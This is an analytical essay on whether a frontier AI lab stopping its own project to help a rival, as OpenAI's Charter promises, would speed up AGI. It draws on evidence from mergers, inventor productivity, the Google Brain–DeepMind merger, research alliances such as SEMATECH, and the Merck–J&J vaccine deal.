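The range became famous through *The New M&A Playbook* (2011), a Harvard Business Review article by Christensen, Alton and colleagues that attributed it to "study after study". The consultancy McKinsey treats a failure rate of roughly 70 per cent as common knowledge among researchers in the field. Lev and Gu (2024), in *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years*, found a rate of 70 to 75 per cent, judging deals by sales growth, cost savings and the buyer's share price.

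Many of the older figures come from consultancies that sold advice on avoiding failure. Paul Pautler, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, reviewed their studies in *The Effects of Mergers and Post-Merger Integration* (2003) and found that the result often depended on how they counted deals that made no difference. KPMG (1999) reported that 83 per cent of mergers failed to enhance shareholder value, a figure that combined deals that left it unchanged with deals that reduced it. The table applies both ways of counting to KPMG's first two studies, using the figures Pautler gives.

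| KPMG study | Added value | No change | Reduced value | Failure rate if "no change" counts | Failure rate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 17% | 30% | 53% | 83% | 53% |
| 2001 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 70% | 31% |

In the same 1999 release, KPMG reported that 82 per cent of the executives it interviewed thought their deals had succeeded. Executives are not neutral judges of their own mergers, but they may also have been judging success by something other than shareholder returns. A company can get the factories or engineers it wanted and still lose money for its shareholders because it paid too much.

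Most of these studies compare the buyer's shares with an industry average, so about half of all buyers would fall below it even if mergers had no effect. The percentage of buyers that underperform should therefore be compared with 50 per cent, not zero. A 2025 KPMG study of more than 3,000 deals between listed companies found that 57.2 per cent of buyers destroyed shareholder value, only about 7 percentage points above that baseline.

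*The mythology of M&A failure*, an article in People Matters by a strategy teacher, also argues that high failure rates are unsurprising. A merger has at least five stages, from choosing the target to combining the organisations, and a company that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A few large successes may still gain more than many small failures lose.

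### What the averages show

King, Dalton and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-analyses of Post-acquisition Performance*, pooled 93 studies to estimate how strongly making an acquisition correlates with a company's later results, rather than calculating a failure rate. For buyers, the correlation with share returns was 0.09 on the day of the announcement and roughly zero over the next three weeks. It was −0.10 between six months and three years, and −0.07 after that. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even the −0.10 correlation accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in returns.

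The results also varied far more between studies than chance would produce, so some kinds of deal do well. King and colleagues tested the four characteristics that enough studies had measured, including whether the two businesses were related and whether the buyer had done deals before, but none predicted which deals succeed. A later meta-analysis, *A Meta‐Analytic Integration of Acquisition Performance Prediction* (King, Wang and colleagues, 2021), found that what predicts a good outcome often depends on how performance is measured.

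Meeks and Meeks (2022) are more pessimistic in *The Merger Mystery*. Of the more than 50 studies they reviewed, only a fifth found that the average deal, or a majority of deals, raised combined profits or made the buyer's shareholders richer. They also report an analysis of 4,450 large American deals completed between 2002 and 2017, in which the buyers' shareholders earned 5.3 per cent less over two years than those of similar companies that had made no acquisitions. Optimists and pessimists therefore agree that the average buyer gains or loses only a little, which is a much weaker claim than that nine in ten mergers fail.

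None of these numbers measure research speed. A lab that joined to keep the Charter's promise might not charge anything, so the leader could hardly overpay. Several of the causes of failure that Lev and Gu identify would also be absent, such as buying a company in an unrelated industry or paying the chief executive a bonus for closing the deal. *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early* (Cronqvist and Pély, 2026) reports that nearly half of all mergers are eventually undone, but that takes ten years on average, so it would matter little here.

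Their warning about large targets does apply. Large targets are hard to absorb because many employees on both sides change jobs and the two companies must agree on a single set of procedures. Most of the consultancies Pautler reviewed also found that mergers of equals succeed less often than others, although mergers within an industry succeed more often. Two frontier labs would be in the same industry and might well be similar in size.

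### Inventors after a takeover

The People Matters article recommends judging technology deals by patents and product launches instead of share returns. Several research groups have done this, and they mostly find that the acquired company's researchers produce less.

Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, followed the patents of 3,933 inventors whose drug companies had been acquired. When the buyer integrated the company, the inventors' output generally fell, and it fell most among those who lost the most status. The helper's strongest researchers, whom the leader would most want, would therefore be at the greatest risk of becoming less productive. A chief scientist who used to decide what 500 colleagues worked on would join the leader as one senior researcher among many, while a junior engineer would lose almost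 no status.

Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that inventors at acquired chip companies became less productive than inventors at companies that had stayed independent. Over time, their output came to resemble that of the buyer's own inventors. Kapoor and Lim attributed the shortfall to weaker incentives, since a good idea raises the value of an inventor's shares much more in a small company than in a large one.

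They also found that acquired inventors produced more when the two companies had similar routines, when their skills overlapped moderately, and when the acquired company was large relative to the buyer. Two frontier labs would meet the size condition, but their skills overlap almost completely. The finding on size seems to conflict with Lev and Gu's warning about large targets. Both may be right, because a large research group can keep its own ways of working, which helps its inventors but hurts the buyer's financial results.

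Patents are an imperfect measure of how a merger affects a research team. Buyers tend to choose companies that have recently done well, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, and a new owner may patent less. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) separates outcomes that a fall in patents can hide: an inventor may stay and produce less, leave and invent for an unrelated company, or move into a job that produces no patents. A leading lab would lose the researcher's output in each case, but only a departure could strengthen a third lab.

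### Who leaves

Employees often leave after their company is acquired. Daniel Kim used US census records to compare workers from acquired high-tech start-ups with regular hires of similar skills and experience. According to Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 per cent of the regular hires.

If 200 researchers moved to the leader, those rates would mean losing 66 people in the first year instead of 24. In the earlier example of a leader with 500 researchers and a year of work left, the help cut that year to 9.6 months. If a third of the newcomers left as soon as they had learned the job, the leader would finish after about 10.3 months, three weeks later than if they had stayed but still sooner than without the help.

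Kim (2020) argues in *Organizational Mismatch* that acquired workers leave because, unlike regular hires, they did not choose their new employer. Most learn about the deal only when it is done. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2022), he finds that acquisitions also make employees considerably more likely to start their own companies, perhaps because the new owner does not take up their ideas. A merger meant to shorten the AI race could partly defeat its purpose if it drove out a dozen senior researchers and they founded another competitor, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic.

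### Drug mergers and the number of projects

*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) studied whole companies rather than individual inventors. It compared merged European drug makers with similar ones that had not merged, using propensity score matching, which pairs each merged company with others that were about equally likely to merge, given their characteristics. Patenting and research spending fell substantially after the mergers. They also fell at competitors that took no part, by more than 20 per cent within four years, according to Fierce Pharma.

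Part of the decline inside the merged companies is deliberate. Drug companies often buy rivals that are developing similar medicines, and then have little reason to pay for both projects. Total research falls, but the surviving project need not slow down. A leader that wanted one model as soon as possible would likewise cancel the helper's competing training run and lose nothing.

The decline among competitors is more interesting, because a stop-and-assist promise is meant to achieve roughly that. Haucap and colleagues find the pattern consistent with a model of a patent race between companies that already spend heavily on research, as the frontier labs do. If it carried over, a third lab might ease off after the other two merged. That is a lot to infer from medicines, which take a decade to develop and are then protected by patents. A third lab only weeks behind might just as well speed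 up.

Bonaimé and Wang (2022), in *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation*, found that drug mergers led to more changes in labelling and manufacturing but not to more approvals of new drugs. A merged lab might therefore do well if reaching AGI mainly means running known methods at a larger scale, but these results are less encouraging if it still requires a discovery.

### Integration or autonomy

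The leader would have to decide how closely to combine the two organisations. If the helper's researchers stay in their own building, with their own managers and code, they go on working as before, but the leader gets only what they send over, and much of that won't fit its training software. If they join the leader's teams, their work goes straight into the next model, but they lose the tools, colleagues and habits that made them productive.

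Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006) call this the coordination-autonomy dilemma in *Organizing for innovation*, which studied large companies that had bought small technology firms. Absorbing a firm into the buyer's own organisation (structural integration) made new products less likely immediately after the deal. The effect lasted longer for firms that had not yet launched a product, but in both cases it disappeared as the firms' work matured.

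In a summary for managers, the Smeal College of Business at Pennsylvania State University says that immediate integration slows an acquired firm's innovation at first and improves it later. It advises against integrating gradually or while researchers are exploring most intensively. For a lab, the better time would be just after it has finished a large model and before it has chosen the methods for the next. But leading labs overlap their projects, so that time may never come.

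Executives tend to favour fast integration. In a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that Pautler describes, 79 per cent regretted not integrating faster. Accenture, another consultancy, concluded that success depended less on overall speed than on where and when a company moved quickly.

A buyer can sometimes avoid integrating the company it acquires. Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009) argue that integration may be necessary when the two sides' work is closely interdependent, as when a buyer wants a component for its own product, but that common ground between them can take its place. Frontier labs have a lot of common ground, including a shared technical vocabulary and many researchers who used to work together. But work on a large model is extremely interdependent. For example, a change to the data can spoil a setting that another team chose for the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the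 model during training.

Different teams could therefore get different treatment. The helper's experts on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, would have to join the leader's organisation to be of much use. Its safety testers could stay where they were and examine each model from outside, which might also make their findings more independent. Meta employed Virtue AI's staff only briefly, which suggests that absorbing even a small safety team can go wrong.

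### Are the first two years the worst?

With only about two years left when the Charter's suggested trigger is met, the leading lab would go through all of a merger's early disruption and perhaps see few of its later benefits. Studies of research output point to an early slump. Puranam, Singh and Zollo found the damage immediately after the deal, and a third of the acquired workers in Kim's study had left within a year.

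Nobody has dated the recovery precisely. Patents follow the work behind them by months or years, so they are no good for measuring a dip that lasts two quarters. The financial studies cover longer periods, but they measure returns rather than research. King and colleagues found the weakest returns between six months and three years after the announcement, and KPMG found that buyers' returns dropped by an average of 7.4 per cent in the two years after closing.

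To illustrate how much the slump could matter, suppose a leader with 500 researchers merges with a helper that also has 500. In a mild case, the reorganisation cuts the first-year output of the leader's staff by 20 per cent and the helper's staff by 50 per cent. In a severe case, the cuts are 40 and 75 per cent. In both cases, a third of the helper's staff have left by the end of the year, and everyone else is back to full speed. The leader also gets the helper's chips, so compute grows along with the staff.

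| Work left without a merger | Finish after a mild first year | Finish after a severe first year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 months | 7.1 months |
| 12 months | 9.2 months | 13.1 months |
| 24 months | 17.0 months | 20.3 months |

In the severe case, the merger saves time only if the leader had more than 14.7 months of work left. These percentages are guesses, since no study has measured them for an AI lab, but they show why the merger date matters as much as the date of the promise. If a helper opened talks two years before AGI and spent a year on negotiations and antitrust approval, the merger would start with 12 months left. A severe first year would then delay the leader by about a month.

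### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest case in AI is the merger of Google's two main research labs. Google Brain started inside the company in California in 2011. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and left it unusually independent. The two labs competed for chips and prestige, and both built large language models, Brain with PaLM and DeepMind with Gopher and Chinchilla. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google was behind in a technology that its own researchers had largely invented.

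Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the new Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist. Pichai said that combining the teams would "significantly accelerate" progress. Dean later recalled writing a one-page memo arguing that Google was being stupid by splitting its people and computing power among separate efforts.

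The labs did not combine smoothly. The Information reported in the summer of 2023 that they had disagreed about which training software to use and settled on a mixture of both labs' software, so some researchers had to learn unfamiliar tools. DeepMind had also given up its own chatbot project. A year later Bloomberg reported that some researchers disliked the new emphasis on products. Google also kept reorganising, moving more model-building teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024 and the team behind the Gemini app that October, eighteen months after the merger.

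Google announced the first joint model, Gemini 1.0, on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger, and released its largest version in February 2024. The work had started before the merger, since The Information reported on the joint project in March 2023. In Google's own tests, the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard benchmarks, but GPT-4 had been available for most of a year by then.

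The merged lab had a competitive model within a year but took about two years to reach the front. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare models' answers. After Gemini 3 came out that November, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red". Google DeepMind has stayed among the three leading labs since.

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind is limited evidence of how a merger between separate companies would go. The two labs already had the same owner, trained models on the same Google-designed chips and used much of the same underlying software. Google didn't need anyone's permission to combine them or have to value one lab's shares against the other's, yet it was still moving teams around a year and a half later. Two labs with different investors, cloud suppliers and secrets should expect more trouble.

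The merger's contribution is also hard to separate from that of Google's other investments, because nobody knows how Brain and DeepMind would have done with the same money if they had stayed separate. Google spent heavily on new data centres, and in 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He became one of Gemini's technical leaders.

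Google's situation in 2023 also differed from that of a leader close to AGI. Google was behind, and both its labs put their effort into a new model. A leader in the Charter's sense would already have a project under way, so it would have more to lose from disruption. But it would get one of the same benefits as Google, whose two labs had been training rival models and could now put their chips into one. Those extra chips would be the main thing a leader gained from absorbing a helper.

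### Would a shared mission make a difference?

Supporters of the Charter's promise could object that all this evidence comes from commercial deals. Companies merge to cut costs or remove a competitor, and their employees know it. People who gave up their own project because they believed a safer lab should finish first might put up with much more than an engineer at an acquired chip company would.

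None of the studies covers a merger made for a public purpose, so the objection can't be tested directly. It is strongest against the financial evidence, because a mission-driven merger could avoid the inflated price, debt and executive bonuses that Lev and Gu blame. It is less convincing about the researchers, who are disrupted mostly by losing status, tools and familiar colleagues. They would lose those whatever the reason for the merger.

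If Kim is right that staff leave because nobody asked them, a board that invoked the clause without consulting employees would have the same problem as any other buyer, however good its motives. OpenAI's Charter has contained the promise since 2018, but probably few employees took the job expecting to work for a rival. In 2023, hundreds threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

DeepMind's history hints at the effects of a strong sense of mission. Its founders cared enough about who would control advanced AI that they spent years negotiating for a legal structure with more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. The merger came two years later, and the complaints about products followed. Mission-driven researchers may resent a merger more than others do if they suspect that the new organisation doesn't share their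 mission. Many researchers at a helper lab would have spent years believing that their own company was the responsible one.

A helper could avoid part of the problem by sending only volunteers, who would be closer to Kim's regular hires than to his acquired workers. Suppose the helper could either transfer 200 researchers by merger or ask the same 200 to volunteer. At Kim's rates, the leader would have 134 of the transferred researchers after a year. About 152 would have to volunteer for the leader to keep as many. Fewer would probably agree, but the leader would also have fewer people to teach, and it would waste less of that teaching on people about to leave.

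## Do research alliances between competitors deliver?

Two labs could avoid the upheaval of a merger by forming a research alliance. They would do some research jointly but stay independent, so researchers would keep their employers and shares, and either company could leave. Studies of alliances in other industries find modest benefits, mostly because the partners stop paying twice for the same research. They contain much less evidence about whether alliances speed research up.

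Partners can work under a contract, each doing its part in its own laboratories, or set up an equity joint venture, a new company they own together. A joint venture makes it harder for partners to withdraw their staff. Sampson (2007), in *R&D Alliances and Firm Performance*, describes a joint venture for disk-drive parts whose parent companies needed its consent to recall an employee they had sent.

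Rivals form alliances to split costs and draw on each other's skills. They can also avoid repeating each other's work, which would matter most to frontier labs because their experiments use scarce compute. If two labs each planned 100 large experiments and 30 of them were the same, together they would need to run 170 instead of 200.

### Why partners hold back

Partners in an alliance usually keep competing outside it. *The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) distinguishes common benefits, which all partners get from the joint work, from private benefits, which one partner gets by using what it has learned in its own business outside the alliance. Competition inside the alliance is worst when a company's private benefits are large compared with the common ones. Each partner then has a reason to learn as fast as it can, teach as little as it can and leave once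 it has what it came for. Management scholars call this a learning race.

Two labs that both kept training their own models would have very large private benefits, since each could use almost any technique its researchers learned from the other in its next model. But *The Scope of Alliances* (1998) argues that what an alliance covers affects the kind of benefits its members get. A joint project on tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, would give each lab little that it could use to overtake the other.

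Companies hold back knowledge from their partners even when the joint work suffers. Nypro, a plastics company, and Vistakon, the contact-lens division of Johnson & Johnson, developed moulds for disposable lenses together. The work required a lot of joint problem-solving, but Nypro's senior managers opposed integrating the two engineering teams more fully. Much of Nypro's technology consisted of trade secrets, and its managers feared that Vistakon's engineers would take them to Nypro's competitors, or that Vistakon would use them to find another way of making lenses or to push down Nypro's prices. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, use the case to explain why partners may refuse to share knowledge that both of them need. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) describes the problem more generally, arguing that being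 a good partner invites exploitation, which undercuts the joint learning.

Learning races may be rarer than the theory implies. *A Note on the Dynamics of Learning Alliances* (2000) calls Khanna and colleagues' framework somewhat disconnected from how companies manage alliances. Arora and colleagues cite several studies in which few companies seemed to be racing. They also repeat the objection that a company has no reason to enter a race it expects to lose.

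### How often alliances end

A *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by the consultant David Ernst estimated that about half of alliances succeed and that joint ventures last five to seven years on average. Other estimates of the failure rate for joint ventures range from 40 to 60 per cent.

The average life span of ventures doesn't measure their success rate, because it includes ventures that ended when one partner bought out the other or the work was done. In a Chinese review of research on how alliances end, He, Chen and colleagues (2019) criticise most studies for treating any ending as a failure, although they report that about 90 per cent of endings are unplanned. Ernst argued that most alliances last too long.

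The age of the ventures matters too, because a sample of mostly young ones makes joint ventures seem more durable than they are. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* accounts for this by calculating, for 92 American manufacturing ventures, what share of those that reached each year of life ended during that year. It attributes the ventures' fragility to conflict between the partners.

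*When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996) tested that explanation on joint ventures in the electronics industry. Ventures whose partners competed with each other outside the agreement were significantly less likely to survive. The risk of failure peaked in the middle of a venture's life.

A stop-and-assist alliance formed two years before AGI might finish its work before most alliances break up. If joint ventures ended at a steady rate and lasted six years on average, about 28 per cent would end within two years, the period the Charter suggests for its trigger. The share would be smaller if the risk of breaking up started low and rose. But a partner can stay for the full two years and still withhold its best work.

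### SEMATECH

The best-known alliance of direct competitors is SEMATECH. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because Japanese companies were taking their customers. SEMATECH's budget was roughly $200 million a year, and the US defence department paid a little under half of it. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for between 6 and 30 months. SEMATECH worked on the machines and methods for making chips, and did not design or sell the chips on which its members competed.

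According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), SEMATECH should raise its members' total research spending if it committed them to research that benefits the whole industry, which no company would pay for alone, and lower it if it let them share work they had been duplicating. Irwin and Klenow studied 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, comparing members with non-members. They estimated that membership cut a company's research spending by about 1.4 per cent of its sales, or roughly $300 million a year for the members together.

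That estimate counts the members' dues, about $100 million a year, as research spending. If it is right, their separate research fell by about $400 million, which is twice SEMATECH's whole budget, so each dollar of joint research replaced two dollars of separate research.

There are reasons to doubt a saving that large. The data covered only six of the 14 members. Members' research spending rose slightly after 1987, from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales, while other companies' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. The estimated saving therefore assumes that members' spending would otherwise have followed the same trend as other companies'. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. "Only marginally significant" seems harsh, since seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight estimates are statistically significant at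 the usual 5 per cent level.

It is even less clear whether SEMATECH sped up innovation. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on members' productivity, but their results were too imprecise to show anything. The American chip industry recovered after 1987, but the dollar had fallen, the United States had made a trade agreement with Japan, and demand was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year.

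Other companies were less happy. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had drifted from developing production methods towards giving money to equipment makers. That funding had grown from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. In Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992), a critic of government subsidies for industry called SEMATECH's record a warning rather than a blueprint.

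SEMATECH's most likely benefit was ending duplicated research. The first half of the Charter's promise, to stop competing, would bring the same benefit without an alliance, because a helper that stops training frontier models no longer repeats the leader's experiments and frees the chips it used for them. An alliance would have to add something else, such as the helper's knowledge, to get the leader to AGI sooner.

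### Japan's research consortia

Japan tried research alliances on a much larger scale. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied about 145 consortia that companies formed between 1980 and 1992 with government support. They counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project and compared them with those of similar companies outside it. After they allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gain was about 5 per cent more US patents, much smaller than a simple comparison had suggested. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), they found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research, the opposite of what SEMATECH's members seem to have done.

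Members of Japanese consortia also appear to have held back. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their research. Members patented more than outsiders, but their lead shrank by about three-quarters between the fifth and eighth years, when many projects were ending, and then jumped. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies delayed patenting until they could keep the patents, though members may also have needed time to build on the joint results. Companies said in interviews that they often ran their own parallel programmes when a technology looked commercially promising. A lab might likewise lend staff to a joint project while its best people worked on its own model.

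Some consortia did much better than others. Among the smaller group whose managers answered a survey, consortia whose research was one standard deviation more basic than average produced about a third more patents. Basic research is far from any product, so members can share it without helping a competitor's products. Members with similar technology also did better, by about 14 per cent per standard deviation, probably because they could understand and use each other's work. Members that sold competing products did about 8 per cent worse, but this effect was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Extra money made little difference.

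Two frontier labs have very similar technology and sell nearly the same products, so these findings have opposite implications for them. A pair of companies identical in both respects would produce about 6 per cent fewer patents than the average consortium member in one version of Branstetter and Sakakibara's analysis, and about 20 per cent more in another. Neither figure is reliable, because the government usually avoided putting direct rivals in the same consortium, and the average overlap in products was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

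The finding on basic research is easier to apply. The last two years before AGI would probably involve a lot of applied work, such as preparing and running very large training runs, and the studies give the least reason to expect much from an alliance on that kind of work. Research on why models deceive their testers, or how to read their internal activity, is closer to the basic research that did well in Japan. The leading lab could also use it without giving the helper its training recipe.

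### Partners who know the same things

Sampson's study raises a different doubt, that two similar labs may have little to teach each other. It covers 463 research alliances that telecommunications equipment companies began between 1991 and 1993. Sampson scored how much partners' technology differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, by comparing the fields in which they held patents. If one company has three patents in radio and four in switching, and its partner has four in radio and three in switching, they score 0.04. If the partner instead has three in switching and four in optics, they score 0.52.

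She then estimated how many patents a typical company would obtain in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited. The estimate was 27 with a very similar partner, 83 with a partner that had nothing in common with the company, and highest, at 398, with a score of 0.62. Companies need partners similar enough to understand but different enough to learn from.

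The low figure for similar partners, which would include two frontier labs, rests on very little data. More than half of the observations in Sampson's sample have the maximum difference score of 1, and the average is 0.94. Her estimate for near-identical partners therefore comes mainly from the shape of a curve she fitted to quite different ones. Branstetter and Sakakibara studied a much larger number of similar partners and found that similarity helped, but they fitted a straight line, which could not have shown whether an intermediate level of similarity works best. Neither study shows how much a lab would gain from an alliance with a close rival.

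Patents are also a crude measure of what two labs know. Anthropic and OpenAI might work in exactly the same fields but have discovered different things.

Sampson found that a joint venture improved an alliance's results mainly when the partners had very different technology. Similar partners understand each other easily, and a contract lets them decide faster because each can act without a joint board's approval, so two labs with a year or two left would probably do better with a contract. Alliances that aimed at a new generation of technology also produced about 30 per cent fewer patents than those with more moderate aims, although that result is statistically weak. She suggests that such projects are riskier, and an AGI project would be about as ambitious as any.

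### What AI labs have done together

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, and both published their results in August. In one of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. The labs shared access and findings, but not their training methods, unreleased models or model parameters.

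Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing while they cooperated. Wired reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Sharing is voluntary, and according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the public knows very little about how it works, so outsiders can't tell how much the members hold back.

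OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety, but the three companies have not published what they exchanged. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and both brought forward their move to newer standards to the first half of 2027. The labs coordinated the warning and the timetable, but they made the discoveries separately.

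None of these arrangements pooled research aimed at making models more capable. Proposals for more cooperation mostly leave it out too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that labs report accidents to each other, share computing power only for safety work, and build models together only for testing and evaluation.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI comes closest to a capability alliance between companies that both train large models. It suggests that a contract can give a partner rights to a model without getting the engineers to explain how they made it. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, but The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had complained on a call that OpenAI was not giving Microsoft documentation on how it had trained its o1 model to reason before answering.

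### Would a helper that has stopped competing hold back?

Supporters of a stop-and-assist promise can reply that all of this concerns partners that keep competing. A helper that has given up its own AGI project can't use the leader's secrets in its next model, and it loses little by sharing its own secrets. In Khanna and colleagues' terms, its private benefits are close to zero.

If the helper stopped its own frontier training, the leader could also become more open. Arora and colleagues point out that companies sometimes limit their own ability to learn so that partners will trust them, and they cite internal walls at Intel, Toyota and Cisco that appear to serve this purpose. Shutting down frontier training goes much further than separating two teams. The leader would still worry that the helper might start again, or that one of the helper's researchers might take what they had learned to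 a third lab.

The reply is weaker if the helper wants something in return. Arora and colleagues model an alliance in which the partners share their knowledge first and bargain over the proceeds afterwards, when either could leave and use what it has learned. In the table's example, the finished project is worth 100 and sharing costs each partner 10. Each partner gets what it could have made by leaving, plus half of what remains.

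| Situation after sharing | Leader could make alone | Helper could make alone | Leader gets | Helper gets | Helper's gain after its costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both still compete | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Helper has stopped | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 | −5 |
| Helper has stopped, and the leader has limited its freedom to go on alone | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 | 25 |

In the second case, the helper would rather not share its knowledge, even though the project would be worth far more than it cost. Once the helper stops its own project, it has no alternative, and the leader can take the helper's knowledge and leave. A binding agreement would solve this, but Arora and colleagues assume that partners can't write one, because nobody can specify in advance what knowledge the work will create. The leader would instead have to limit its own options, for instance by giving the helper shares before any researchers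 moved to the leader's project.

A helper that cared only about its mission, the attitude OpenAI's Charter implies, would have no financial reason to hold back, because it wouldn't care how the profits were split. But it would still want the leader to test its models properly, and sharing everything would weaken its bargaining power over safety as well as money. Helping in stages would preserve some of that power, but only by withholding some help.

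If several labs helped the same leader, the leader would gain little by taking secrets from one that it had already learned from another. Arora and colleagues find that this kind of overlap can make partners more willing to share. But if two helpers could do each other's jobs, the leader could learn from one, drop it and finish with the other. Two frontier labs would probably overlap in both their secrets and their abilities.

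The researchers would also have to be willing to share what they know. Even if their company stopped competing, some would have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves, because those ideas could help them get a job at a third lab. Executives from SEMATECH's member companies told government auditors that its technology spread most easily through contact between people, which a legal agreement can do little to enforce.

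A helper that lent the leader chips could take them back, so it could share its methods and failed experiments freely and still keep some bargaining power, at least until the leader could replace the chips.

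## Has a competitor ever stopped its own project to help a rival's?

The effect of one side giving up is easier to see in two well-documented cases than in research alliances, where partners usually keep competing. In 2021 the American drug maker Merck dropped its own Covid-19 vaccines and agreed to make a rival's. In 1943 Britain gave up on building its own atomic bomb during the war and sent scientists to work on the American one. Both helpers had already lost the race, and governments did much of the arranging. Even so, Merck's help came too late to matter much, and people still disagree about how much Britain's mattered.

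### Merck and Johnson & Johnson

Merck abandoned its COVID-19 vaccine candidates in January 2021. On 27 February, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Merck to Manufacture J&J Vaccine*, American regulators authorised a single-dose vaccine from Johnson & Johnson (J&J), but the company had few doses to ship. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA helps facilitate historic Merck-J&J COVID-19 vaccine collaboration* (2021) lists making the active ingredient, or drug substance, and filling vials with the finished vaccine as two of J&J's biggest bottlenecks. On 2 March President Biden announced that Merck would help with both. Merck would make the drug substance, the harder job, in Durham, North Carolina, and fill vials in West Point, Pennsylvania.

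The White House took credit for bringing the companies together, but according to BioWorld, the White House press secretary backtracked when a reporter pointed out that they had been talking before Biden took office. The government's clearer contribution was money and supplies. Merck (2021) announced that BARDA, a federal agency for medical emergencies, would provide up to $268.8 million to adapt Merck's factories for Covid-19 vaccines and medicines. The government also invoked the Defense Production Act, which let it give Merck's orders for equipment and materials priority.

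DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Merck & Co. To Manufacture J&J's COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the health department forecast that J&J would deliver about 100 million doses by the end of May instead of June, and would eventually double its American capacity to make drug substance. Johnson & Johnson (2021) said it expected to supply more than it had promised.

According to Fox Business' *J&J slashes production of its unpopular COVID-19 shot*, West Point's first doses did not come out until late 2021, seven to ten months after the announcement, and went mainly to other countries. Durham had still made no commercial doses by late 2022. There seems to be no public count of the vials West Point filled.

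A person familiar with the project blamed technical problems at the plant and late deliveries of ingredients and parts. Some parts were late because the government had stopped prioritizing J&J's orders before the factories were ready.

By then few people wanted the vaccine, partly because it carried a rare but serious risk of blood clots. Americans had received about 19 million J&J doses, compared with roughly 650 million of the original Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. In October 2022 J&J began arbitration against Merck, and Merck made counterclaims. Neither company said what the dispute was about.

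J&J's ordinary contractors had mixed results too. Aspen Pharmacare in South Africa made 225 million doses. Emergent BioSolutions, an American manufacturer that the government had also helped to bring in, had to destroy tens of millions of doses after contamination at its Baltimore plant. J&J later paid Emergent $50 million to settle their dispute, according to Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson pays $50M to resolve its ugly divorce with Emergent*. So Merck's troubles may have had little to do with its being a rival. Complicated manufacturing is hard to move to another company's plant, and when demand falls, the companies involved argue about who should pay.

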